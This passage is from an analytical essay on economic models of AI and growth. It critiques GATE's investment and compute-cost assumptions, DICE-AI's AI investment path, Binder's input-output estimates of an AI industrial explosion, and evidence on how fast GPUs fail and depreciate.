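| 30 | 1.15 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 10 | 27 |
| 200 | 2 | 39 | 125 |

The last column matters most for the split between compute and capital. Even when the compute stock isn't growing, the last chip costs about four times the basic price, so it has to earn about four times as much to be worth buying.

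Some evidence supports the two-year timescale, since chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. The exponent is a judgement, and *GATE* allows values from 3 to 5. Across that range, adding as much compute as already exists costs 4.3 to 24 times the basic price.

The formula also counts operations instead of chips, so it can add a surcharge for factory expansion when no factory has expanded. Suppose real spending at the basic price stays the same while hardware improves by 27.5 percent a year. The stock of operations will eventually grow at that rate too, so additions must equal 57.5 percent of the stock each year, and they cost 4.4 times the basic price.

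Epoch AI's documentation overstates these costs in an example with a one-year timescale and quadratic costs. It says that investing an amount equal to the existing stock in a year means losing around 70 percent of the money. Under the formula, the amount bought, as a share of the existing stock, solves *x* + *x*²/2 = 1, so *x* is 0.73 and the loss is about 27 percent. The documentation seems to report the share that survives as the share lost. Under the steeper defaults for compute, the same spending would lose 63 percent.

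### How much the planner invests

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with GATE's default settings, the planner starts by spending 24 percent of world output on AI, or about 25 trillion dollars in 2025. That is 125 times GATE's estimate of actual spending on compute, which is 200 billion dollars. World output then grows by 23 percent in 2027, a prediction that Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

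GATE also includes a version in which the planner undervalues research and sees a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks. In this version, initial AI investment falls to about 15 percent of output, which is still about 80 times actual spending.

According to the post that launched *GATE* three months earlier, investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world output. This figure is a lower bound and covers only the supply of compute, whereas AI investment in the model also includes hardware and software research. In the same post, the default settings immediately assign 20 percent of output, nearly 20 trillion dollars, to AI development. This seems to be the same quantity as the later 24 percent, but neither post explains the difference. The defaults may have changed between March and June, or the solver may have reached a slightly different plan, since the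 documentation warns of optimisation errors.

Most of the 25 trillion dollars would go toward the higher price of adding chips quickly. By default, AI starts with 10<sup>28</sup> operations of computation a year, which would cost only 10 billion dollars at the basic price. If the whole 25 trillion went into chips, the formula implies that it would buy 5.4 times the existing stock, at about 460 times the basic price. With a starting stock ten times as large, the price would still be 88 times the basic one. The steep cost curve therefore does surprisingly little to discourage spending, though it severely limits what the spending buys. In the model, the money spent above the basic price is lost, whereas in a real market much of it would be profit for chipmakers.

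The growth figures are easier to understand. When digital workers are plentiful on every task they can do, and people move freely to the remaining tasks, output grows at roughly

$$(1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho}\right)\frac{\dot f}{1-f}$$

where *f* is the share of tasks that AI can do, $\dot f$ is its yearly increase, and α is the 0.35 exponent on capital. If AI can do 30 percent of tasks and gains another 10 percentage points a year, this comes to 24 percent growth before ordinary capital expands at all. Effective training compute has to grow about 4.6-fold a year to sustain that pace.

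Potlogea and Ho were surprised to find growth above 20 percent with only 30 percent of tasks automated, and they conclude that people overrate Baumol's bottlenecks. The formula suggests a narrower conclusion, that the bottlenecks remain but growth is fast because the ceiling on output keeps rising. If automation stopped at 30 percent, growth would soon stop too. The ceiling's continued rise depends on the assumed link between training compute and automation. If displaced workers could not change tasks, the same progress would produce 14 percent growth instead of 24. In Potlogea and Ho's most cautious run, which adds that assumption to the two above, output grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive only around full automation.

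### Why the planner invests before AI earns much

Training must increase 230-fold before AI can do any new task, so the first few years of investment produce very little. Potlogea and Ho justify the spending by the large gain from reaching full automation sooner. The world's workers earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, and full automation would transfer much of that to AI.

The value of bringing full automation forward depends on how far away it is. Suppose it is ten years away and output grows by 20 percent a year until then. Labour income grows with output, but the planner's interest rate in such an economy is 34 percent. A year's labour income ten years from now is then worth about 12 trillion dollars today, so an outlay of 25 trillion would have to bring full automation forward by about two years to pay for itself. Partial automation helps to justify the outlay because it raises output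 long before full automation arrives.

Expanding compute quickly costs much more than expanding it gradually, which is another reason to start early. Ignoring depreciation, quadrupling the compute stock in one year costs 300 times the basic value of the original stock, while doubling it in each of two years costs 30 times that value. Chips lose 30 percent of their capacity a year, but in *GATE* the training they have already done accumulates and never depreciates. Depreciation therefore discourages early investment less than it would if chips only ran digital workers.

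At the starting rates, a dollar buys more than twice as much effective compute each year as it did the year before, which gives the planner a reason to delay buying chips. But most of that gain comes from software, which also improves chips bought earlier, so a planner who buys now misses only the 27.5 percent from better hardware.

Some of the money comes from delaying the replacement of ordinary capital, which wears out slowly. Skipping a year's replacement frees 29 trillion dollars and lowers output by only 2.3 percent. The default starting values also make ordinary capital a poor investment. Another dollar of it adds 8.6 cents a year to output but loses 6.5 cents to wear, a net return of 2.1 percent, which is below the planner's 5 percent discount rate. The planner would therefore let buildings and machines run down even without AI. The net return would be 6.3 percent if the stock started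 at 300 trillion dollars, the figure in the first section for an economy that grows by 3 percent. So the shift away from ordinary capital probably comes partly from an overestimate of the starting stock.

### The gap between the plan and real spending

Nobody spends anything close to 25 trillion dollars, which is puzzling if that is the right amount. Potlogea and Ho first consider the explanation that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. Adding this to the model barely changes investment in 2025, which suggests to them that other factors also matter.

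The test is weak, however. GATE divides research spending by a factor, 10 in this run, before calculating its effect on progress. Because progress depends on spending to the power of 0.14, the division slows progress by only 28 percent. Other things equal, the planner would cut research by about 31 percent, whereas an investor who kept a tenth of the benefits would cut it by 93 percent. The formula printed in the *GATE* paper also works backwards, since a larger factor makes another dollar of research look more productive. The factor does not apply to investment in chips, although a chip owner may also capture only part of the value that the chips create.

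Doubt about how far automation can go makes a bigger difference, but the planner still invests 15 percent of output. Potlogea and Ho suggest other explanations: investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, may not know what it will cost to automate physical work, or may dislike unfamiliar risks and follow what others do. Investors may also see something wrong with the model. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause, but they still regard the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI development might do.

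That inference seems shaky when the gap is more than a hundredfold. The planner knows that full automation is possible and how much computation it requires, and owns everything that results. Epoch AI's documentation says that early investment in the model can differ greatly from today's because the model solves for the best plan, and recommends using GATE for qualitative patterns. The finding that investment comes well before revenue is more believable than the amount of investment.

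### Criticism and replies

The most obvious omission is robots. *GATE* includes physical tasks as well as office work but assumes software can do both without extra equipment. Its launch post acknowledges this and cites the 20 percent of output that goes to AI as an example of an unrealistic result. In a podcast review, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) point out that full automation would include the work of people who mine diamonds by hand, and that somebody would have to build all the robots. The omission biases the split between compute and capital as well as the growth rate, because the planner can spend on chips what a real economy would have to spend on machines for the chips to control.

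Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of such fast growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. When they chose the interactive version's most pessimistic settings, growth still reached 10 percent in 2030. They argue that a useful model should allow for the possibility that growth doesn't take off. Epoch AI's documentation offers a way to limit automation to, say, 80 percent of tasks, but reports similar results until automation reaches the limit, as long as the limit is high enough.

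They also object to the single elasticity of substitution, which makes trimming hedges and driving a bus exactly as interchangeable as any other pair of tasks. Golub thinks the more serious problem is that the elasticity never changes. AI systems that assist experienced workers today may replace or supervise them later, and many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold after such a change. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that real substitution patterns are more complex and will change over time. Potlogea and Ho argue in general defence that once a modeller has added enough extra bottlenecks, one has to ask whether they are simply forcing the answer they want.

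A single planner also trains each AI system once. Real companies compete, so Benzell and Fradkin suggest dividing the model's training compute by five to represent five leading laboratories doing the same work. Under GATE's automation function, this would lower the share of tasks that AI can do at any given date by about 11 percentage points. They doubt that it would delay automation by much more than a year. They also worry that people who expect to be rich soon may spend more now, perhaps by more than the model allows, which would leave less to invest.

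Golub wants the model to include taxes and subsidies. Markets might invest too little in AI research because others share the benefits, but they might also invest too much, because companies don't bear all the harm they risk causing or because they are racing for a monopoly. He also dislikes the idea of accumulating labour. People accumulate algorithms and specialised equipment, and a digital worker exists only while someone runs it. Putting it this way changes none of the equations, but it is a more accurate description of what the savings buy.

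In *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that GATE in effect ignores superhuman AI. As far as he can tell, better AI systems in the model don't make research more productive or build chip factories faster, and he considers these assumptions fatal. The model's 95th-percentile scenario is much less aggressive than what he considers the median case. He also notes that GATE has no category for computation spent on research experiments, which he believes use more of it than either training or useful work.

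*GATE* also makes the conservative assumption that productivity is constant, so AI can do people's jobs but cannot speed up science in general. The paper defends this on practical grounds. If productivity responded to research, consumption could grow without limit at many settings, and the planner's problem would become very hard to solve unless the model also limited energy and materials.

Potlogea and Ho reply to both groups that their objections point in opposite directions, and they recommend moderate confidence that AI will greatly accelerate growth. But opposite errors need not cancel, and these affect different parts of the result. Adding robots would change what the planner buys first, while adding scientific progress would mainly change what happens later.

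GATE is least reliable after full automation. Training has value in the model only because it lets AI do more tasks, so the planner stops training once AI can do them all. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since better AI could do valuable things that no person can. The simpler equations in the second section are a better guide to the final split between compute and ordinary capital.

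### An investment rate that falls and then rises

DICE-AI, the model in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, also has a planner who looks ahead, but in this model the best rate of AI investment first falls and later rises. A separate sector produces AI services from its own capital and labour. Each year the planner divides the output left after climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions among consumption, general investment and AI investment.

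AI services affect the rest of the economy, where $Y = AK^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, in two ways:

$$\frac{A_{t+1}-A_t}{A_t} = g_t + \theta_A\,(y_t-\bar y_t)\,A_t^{-b}, \qquad \gamma_t = \gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\text{adj}}\,e^{-\theta_\gamma (y_t-\bar y_t)}$$

Here $g_t$ is the productivity growth that would happen anyway, $\bar y_t$ is the amount of AI already implicit in that forecast, and the other symbols are constants.

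In the first equation, which covers innovation, the term $A_t^{-b}$ shrinks as technology improves, so the same amount of AI adds less to growth. This effect dominates at first and lowers the investment rate.

The second equation covers automation, which raises capital's exponent γ. One more percentage point on γ raises output by about ln(*K*/*L*) percent, and this gain increases as the economy accumulates capital per worker. Each doubling of capital per worker makes the point worth another 0.7 percent of output. Automation therefore dominates later and pushes the rate back up. (The starting size of the automation gain depends on the units for capital and labour, a weakness of any model that changes a Cobb-Douglas exponent. And since γ has a ceiling, this force must eventually fade too.)

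*AI worsens climate change* calculates the best rate of AI investment in two scenarios. If AI resembles earlier information technology, the rate without climate damage is about 2.1 percent of output in 2050 and 3.7 percent in 2100. If AI resembles an industrial revolution, the rate in 2100 is 5.1 percent under weak climate policy and 12.7 percent if governments limit warming to 2°C. Warming reduces future output and the return on AI capital, so climate policy makes AI a better investment.

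The paper's ratios of climate spending to AI spending imply that AI investment in the industrial-revolution scenario starts surprisingly high, at very roughly 20 trillion dollars in 2025. Because the ratios are rounded, the figure could be anywhere from about 14 to 30 trillion, a range that includes *GATE*'s figure. General capital shrinks at first because the planner diverts investment to AI, as GATE's planner does. Yet income per person in this scenario grows by only 4.1 percent a year in 2100. A planner who is certain of the payoff and can redirect savings freely may want to invest trillions immediately, even without expecting explosive growth.

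DICE-AI has no adjustment costs to slow that first surge, and it gives both kinds of capital the same depreciation rate. If that rate were 10 percent, AI capital growing by 4 percent a year would need annual investment equal to 14 percent of its value. At GATE's 30 percent, it would need 34 percent. The planner would probably then hold less AI capital, so the investment rate would rise less than these figures suggest. But the choice of depreciation rate still affects the level of the investment rate in DICE-AI much more than it affects the fall and later rise.

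## Robots and compute in input-output tables

In *GATE*, the planner can double the world's ordinary capital in a year by paying a surcharge of 50 percent, with no limit on the supply of steel, machine tools or electricity. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, starts from those materials in his essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He estimates that American industry could double about once a year if robots and AI did all the work and production methods stayed as they were in 2017. Surprisingly, robots and compute need only a small part of the investment in his calculation.

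His data are input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aircraft manufacturing, for example, includes the aluminium used per dollar of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account for general readers. The 2017 American tables distinguish about 400 industries. Companion tables list the equipment and structures each industry holds.

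### The maximum self-reproduction rate

In a closed economy, output has four uses. Industries use it up in making other goods, replace worn-out capital with it, add it to the capital stock, or sell it to consumers. Suppose consumers get nothing and every industry grows at the same rate *g*. Then

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

where *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. *A* contains the inputs that each dollar of output uses up, *B* the capital that each dollar of yearly output requires, and *D* the part of that capital that wears out in a year. Only one growth rate and one mix of industries solve the equation with positive outputs. That growth rate is the maximum self-reproduction rate, also called the Von Neumann rate after the mathematician John von Neumann. No plan that uses the same production methods can sustain faster growth.

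A made-up economy with two industries shows how this works. Each dollar of materials uses up 20 cents of materials and requires $1.50 worth of machinery. Each dollar of machinery uses up 50 cents of materials and requires $1 worth of machinery. A tenth of all machinery wears out each year. For supply and use of materials to match, the economy has to produce 1.6 times as much machinery as materials. All the new machinery then goes into replacement and growth, so

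$$1.6 = (g + 0.1)(1.5 + 1.6)$$

and *g* is 0.42 a year. If twice as much machinery wore out, *g* would be 0.32. When all capital wears out at the same rate, each extra percentage point of depreciation lowers growth by exactly one point.

Each industry in this economy uses its inputs in fixed proportions (a CES production function with an elasticity of substitution of zero), so the production methods determine how savings are divided and no separate allocation rule is needed. Return equalisation still holds, because *The AI Industrial Explosion* later shows that there is a set of prices at which every industry earns the same rate of profit, equal to the growth rate.

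### The price of machine labour

Binder first treats labour as free, then adds the cost of replacing people with machines. Physical work needs a robot body, and all work needs compute, including the compute that controls the robots.

A humanoid robot costs a few hundred thousand dollars today. Binder assumes that mass production lowers this to $30,000, reasoning that a robot contains much the same materials and parts as a car. A robot working nearly around the clock at $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

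Binder uses the same central estimate of the brain's computation as Erdil and Besiroglu, 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A server with eight chips performs about 30 times as many. It also runs continuously, while a person works about 2,000 hours a year, so one server replaces about 130 people. Including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs 425,000 dollars. Binder says it pays for itself in about a week. His other figures imply two and a half weeks, since 130 people at 70,000 dollars a year earn 9.1 million dollars, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

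In the model, firms own their robots but rent compute from data centres, which own the servers. The growth rates in the table are continuously compounded, so 0.56 a year means output rises 75 percent in a year.

| How long factories run | Free labour | Priced labour | Robots and compute 10 times as expensive | Doubling time with priced labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
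| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Around the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of every week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

Longer operating hours raise growth more than cheaper robots do. A factory that runs twice as long needs half as much capital per unit of output. Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the last two rows. The growth rates assume that machines wear out with age, regardless of use. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower in the third row and 9 points lower in the fourth. However, the American depreciation figures include obsolescence, which would not occur in an economy with fixed technology, so using them understates growth.

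Paying for machine labour slows growth only slightly because, by rough arithmetic, the equipment costs little compared with existing capital. At these prices, replacing one person takes about 3,300 dollars of compute and 7,500 dollars for a quarter of a robot. Replacing all 180 million American workers would cost about 2 trillion dollars, even if all their jobs required robots. Binder puts the capital that American industry already uses, including roads and public utilities, at 34 trillion. Growth falls much more in the pessimistic case, which assumes prices ten times higher, because machine labour would then cost 19 trillion. Robots already cost roughly that much higher price today.

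The United States is not unusually well suited to self-reproduction. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser tables. The rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable. The American rate is 0.54, slightly lower than in the detailed tables because averaging over broad sectors hides the most productive industries.

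### Where the investment goes

The fastest-growing economy produces a very different mix of goods from today's.

| Sector | Share of American output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
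| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six sectors' share of output rises from 10 to 62 percent. Binder warns against taking the shares too literally, because prices would change a great deal as the economy reorganised.

These are also shares of gross output, which counts steel once when it is sold and again in the price of the machine made from it, so they differ from shares of investment. If investment is about half of gross output, robots take about 3 percent of investment. Data centres have about three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly sales, and replacing and expanding that capital takes another 2 or 3 percent of investment. Together, robots and compute get only about 5 percent of investment.

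Energy is missing from the table, but it needs a lot of investment relative to its sales. The electricity industry holds about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly sales, two and a half times as much as a data centre. While a power plant is being built, the input-output tables count it as construction and machinery.

In the second section, the growth-maximising economy spent 70 percent of its investment on AI workers. Most of the difference between that result and the input-output result comes from the elasticity of substitution. With Cobb-Douglas production, the economy buys vast numbers of workers when they become cheap. An input-output table fixes the ratio of workers to machines at its 2017 level, so the economy spends less on workers when they become cheap.

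Neither extreme is realistic, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* later tries a case between them. Machine labour costs about 8 percent of a current wage, and Binder lets each industry use more of it in place of other capital, with an elasticity based on factory studies. Robots and compute per unit of output then more than double in half the industries, and other capital per unit of output falls by more than 50 percent in half. If every industry exactly doubled its robots and compute and halved its other capital, the share of investment going to robots and compute would rise from about 5 to about 17 percent. The factory studies measured responses to small changes in wages, so Binder doesn't trust the exact numbers. But the share of savings that goes to robots and compute clearly depends far more on this elasticity than on any detail of the hardware.

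As in the second section, faster growth also shifts investment away from stocks that wear out quickly, but the shift is much larger when proportions are fixed. Suppose compute makes up 5 percent of all capital and depreciates by 30 percent a year, while other capital depreciates by 6.5 percent. Compute then receives 15 percent of investment when the economy grows by 3 percent a year, but only 6 percent when it grows by 79 percent a year.

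### Energy, waiting and consumption

Several things lower the maximum rate. The rows below add them one at a time.

| | Factories run as now | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Priced labour | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Consumption under the planner's rule | 0.23 | 0.32 |

For mining, Binder doubles the capital needed per unit of output to allow for poorer ores and a partial move away from fossil fuels. He estimates that over the first several doublings of the capital stock, copper mines need two to three times as much capital and iron mines about one and a half times as much, but that metals together lower growth by only about 0.02 a year. Fossil fuels matter more, because industry has already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and cheap oil would run out after one or two more doublings.

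Replacing all fossil fuels would lower the round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at costs projected for 2030. Binder has since agreed that four hours is not enough storage. Paying for robots and compute lowers the same rate only from 0.85 to 0.79. Cheaper clean power would therefore do far more for fast growth than cheaper chips.

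Construction lags tie up capital before it produces anything. If a good takes τ years to enter service, an economy growing at rate *g* has to commit

$$e^{g\tau}$$

times as much of it for each unit that comes into service now. At today's interest rates a two-year wait adds about 10 percent to the cost of a factory. At a growth rate of 0.8, output could have grown nearly fivefold in the same two years. Slower growth makes waiting cheaper, so Binder solves for the rate at which the two effects balance. If structures take two years and equipment arrives immediately, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.49.

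The table uses shorter waits, averaging six months for structures and one month for equipment. The average wait is about half the construction time because builders add materials gradually. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews could build a factory in three to six months.

In the last row, a planner weighs present against future consumption, as in *GATE*, and growth roughly halves. With factories running as they do now, the continuous growth rate is 0.23 a year, or 26 percent annually, just below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

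Binder suspects that real economies would save more than such a planner, because countries and companies compete. If two equal countries could each grow at up to 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after two years. This argument is reasonable for rivals but less convincing for households, which gain nothing from producing more than their neighbours.

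### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools, so Binder also models the transition, using coarser tables with 71 sectors.

A simpler calculation gives a feel for the timing. Suppose investors put a fraction σ of today's output into a separate, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it produces and grows at rate *g*. If each dollar of yearly output requires *k* dollars of capital, the new sector matches the old economy after

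$$\frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{gk}{\sigma}\right)$$

years. American investment in physical capital is about 13 percent of output. With *g* at 0.6 and *k* at 3, investing all of that takes four and a half years. Investing a mere 0.1 percent of output takes about twelve and a half, so cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only eight years. The growth rate matters much more than the initial sum.

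This version assumes that investors can spend their money on whatever the new sector needs. The full version drops that assumption by means of a linear program, a method for finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are linear. At each moment a planner chooses how much each industry produces, $x_t$, and how much of each good goes into gross investment, $J_t$. In simplified form the limits are

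$$x_t \ge Ax_t + J_t + c, \qquad 0 \le x_t \le z_t, \qquad J_t \ge 0$$

The first constraint requires output to cover inputs, investment and consumption *c*, which stays at today's level. The second limits each industry's production to its capacity $z_t$, though the planner may leave some capacity idle. The third rules out turning finished capital back into new goods. After replacing what wears out, investment adds to capacity in the proportions that the tables record.

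The planner aims to end with as much capacity as possible in the mix that grows fastest. Other goals would hardly change the plan, because of a result called the turnpike theorem. A planner with a distant goal first moves the economy to its fastest-growing mix, keeps it there for most of the period, and produces whatever the goal requires at the end, much as a driver on a long journey detours to a motorway and leaves it only near the destination. For example, a planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in 20 years would begin by building machine tools.

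Under this plan, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country makes so little of either today. Energy is the slowest-growing of the important sectors, and Binder uses it to measure the size of the economy because every other sector depends on it.

| Years for energy output to double | Factories run as now | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.3 | 2.4 |
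| Second doubling | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Third doubling | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| At the maximum rate | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The start is slow for two reasons. Energy is already a large part of the economy, so fewer resources are left to redirect towards it, and power plants need a lot of capital for what they produce. The machinery industry therefore has to grow before the power industry can. Running factories around the clock helps because it produces more capital goods immediately, before any new factories are built. Free labour would help less, shortening the first doubling only from 4.3 to 4.1 years.

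Robots are again a small item. With factories running around the clock, the economy has about 20 million robots, worth $600 billion, after four years and hundreds of millions after eight years. That would require robot production to grow much faster than it has so far. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots could double in about a year with current physical technology, whereas the most recent doubling took six years.

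### Limits on reinvestment

With consumption fixed, the saving rate rises as the economy grows, passing 60 percent in the second year and approaching 90 percent in the fourth. Binder does not expect people to accept this, so he tries two other rules.

Under the first, consumption grows at a steady rate. This growth can't start immediately because several industries already sell everything they have left over to consumers, so the planner gets a year to build capacity. Even with fairly rapid growth in consumption, energy output doubles in about 3.2 years instead of 2.4, and saving starts at roughly 40 to 50 percent of output.

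The second rule limits saving to a fixed share of output, and the planner must save less if consumption would otherwise fall below today's level. The results below also include construction lags and factories that run around the clock.

| Saving rate | First doubling of energy output: no lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag | Two doublings with a half-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6–5.7 years | 6.0 years |
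| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.5 years |

Raising the saving rate from 30 to 50 percent brings the first doubling forward by about a year. Raising it from 50 to 70 percent gains at most a few months, and going beyond 70 percent gains nothing, because the planner then has enough savings but not enough capital goods. People can give up restaurant meals and hotel rooms, but restaurants and hotels cannot make turbines, and the factories that can are already at full capacity. Making more turbines would require more of these factories, which also take capital goods to build.

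*GATE* represents the same difficulty with an assumed surcharge on rapid expansion. In the input-output model, the limit comes from the production data and loosens as the capital-goods industries grow. The saving rate therefore affects the second doubling more than the first. With a half-year lag, the second doubling takes 1.9 years at the highest saving rates, 2.3 years at 50 percent and 3.2 years at 30 percent.

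Binder lets the planner demolish assets in sectors that a fast-growing economy would not need, such as housing, shops and hospitals, and recover some of their components. These sectors hold most of the United States' fixed assets, which total about 50 trillion dollars. Recovering even an unrealistically large share of the components would bring the doubling of energy output forward by only a few months. People are still using most of the buildings, and a demolished house contains little that a factory could use. Delaying purchases of cars and other durable goods also makes no noticeable difference, because they account for less than 2 percent of consumption.

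### Objections and replies

Chip factories could be a bottleneck that the tables miss. They are complex and slow to build, and one reader of the essays doubted that the industry could double its most advanced production every year with current technology. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of the required capital to slow an economy that already has the right mix of industries, because a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. He was less sure about the transition to that mix, when the tables might hide the bottleneck inside a larger sector.

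How serious this is depends on how much computation a worker's job requires. Binder's central estimate is that 1.4 million servers with about 11 million chips, costing 590 billion dollars, could replace every American worker. But the plausible range around that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. If each job took 100 times as much computation, the servers would cost 59 trillion dollars, more than all the capital that American industry uses today, and compute would become the largest item instead of a minor one. Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase could slow growth considerably, though he expects falling costs to end the slowdown before long. The small share for compute is therefore much less certain than the large shares for machinery and construction.

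Other readers asked who would buy all the output. At the maximum growth rate, the buyers would be other factories, because this economy makes almost nothing for consumers, but that doesn't explain why anyone would want so many factories. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He also calculates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. At that pace output grows tenfold in five and a half years, so ordinary demand could sustain the growth for some years but perhaps not for decades. After that, growth would depend on military competition, new kinds of goods or some other large project.

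An economy that can build its own workers can keep growing without new ideas, as in Prettner's model, so the calculation can show lasting growth even though it holds technology fixed. Fixing technology also makes the estimate low in one respect. When Binder lets industries choose the best existing or historical methods for an economy with cheap labour, including less durable equipment, the maximum rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year.

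The harder part of this objection concerns work that AI cannot do. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, those freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that a former accountant can do the remaining task. If that task took ten years to learn, production would run short of workers much sooner.

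Replacing the planner with a market could slow the transition in ways that are hard to quantify. Investors would have to expand mines and machine-tool factories before the power plants that need them, each relying on the others to follow. Binder expects prices to coordinate much of this investment. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and idle factories would reopen. For a while, more people might work in factories than before. He concedes that investors may be slow to start, which would add to the four or five years in the table. On the other hand, the economy will probably have shifted towards capital goods before AI can do every job.

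Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder addresses part of this by arguing that governments could delay the build-out but would struggle to prevent it, because a country that allowed it would soon be vastly richer than its neighbours. That political claim needs evidence that input-output tables can't provide.

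## How long chips and machines last

Every model so far includes a depreciation rate, but the rates do not all measure the same thing. A chip can break, which reduces the amount of computation the world can do. A working chip can become obsolete, losing value because newer chips do the same job for less. Its owner also writes off the purchase price in its accounts over a fixed number of years, whatever happens to the chip. A growth model requires the rate at which chips fail, and an investor also needs to know how fast they become obsolete. The accounting life matters mainly as evidence of what companies expect.

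### What happened to Titan's chips

The 30 percent rate in *GATE* comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that now trains and runs most AI. According to Epoch AI, these GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Epoch AI calculates the yearly failure rate as one divided by that lifetime, which is 36 percent, but gives it as roughly 30. The data come from *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), which covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation.

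Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, report that 4,220 of the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016 failed. The other 15,099 had not failed when their records ended, and very few of the GPUs installed later failed. Over about 100,000 GPU-years of operation, that is about 4 failures per 100 GPU-years. A failure rate of 30 percent a year would have produced about 30,000 failures.

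Titan's operators also replaced some GPUs as a precaution. More than 30,000 GPUs served in the machine's 18,688 positions, so at least 11,000 were replacements. Even if every replacement counted as a failure, the failure rate would be only about 11 percent a year.

The 2.8 years is probably how long the failed GPUs lasted on average. It leaves out the GPUs that kept working, so it is a poor guide to how long GPUs last in general.

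Most of the failures also had an unusual cause. Titan's GPUs began failing in 2016 because silver sulfide corroded a resistor on their circuit boards, according to a research summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran the machine. Failures were more common in hotter parts of the machine and among GPUs that did more work. Titan's record is therefore not a sound basis for a general failure rate for chips.

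According to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, more than 95 percent of GPUs in the coolest third of each cabinet survived for three years. A failure rate of 30 percent a year would have left only 34 percent. After six years, the share of these GPUs still working ranged from just over 60 percent to more than 90 percent, depending on their exact position.

Goedecke also traces the popular claim that AI chips last three years at most to an anonymous Google engineer whom an investor quoted on social media. But Google has said that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020. Company executives have reasons to make their equipment sound durable. Newer chips also draw more power than Titan's, so they may fail sooner.

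### Accounting lives and resale prices

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) lists the number of years over which large companies depreciate their servers. Microsoft, Alphabet and the cloud company CoreWeave use six years, and Meta uses five and a half. In 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its servers to five years because of the pace of progress in AI. This reversed an earlier trend toward longer periods, as Amazon had gone from three years to four in 2020 (SiliconANGLE, *Resetting GPU depreciation*, 2025).

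A longer accounting life raises reported profits for a while but doesn't change how long a server works. A company that spends 100 billion dollars on servers and writes them off evenly reports a yearly cost of about 33 billion over three years or 17 billion over six. The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by 176 billion dollars between 2026 and 2028, but the research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears were overstated (Fortune, 2025). Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* supports the critics, estimating that a chip's useful life is one to three years because the technology improves so quickly.

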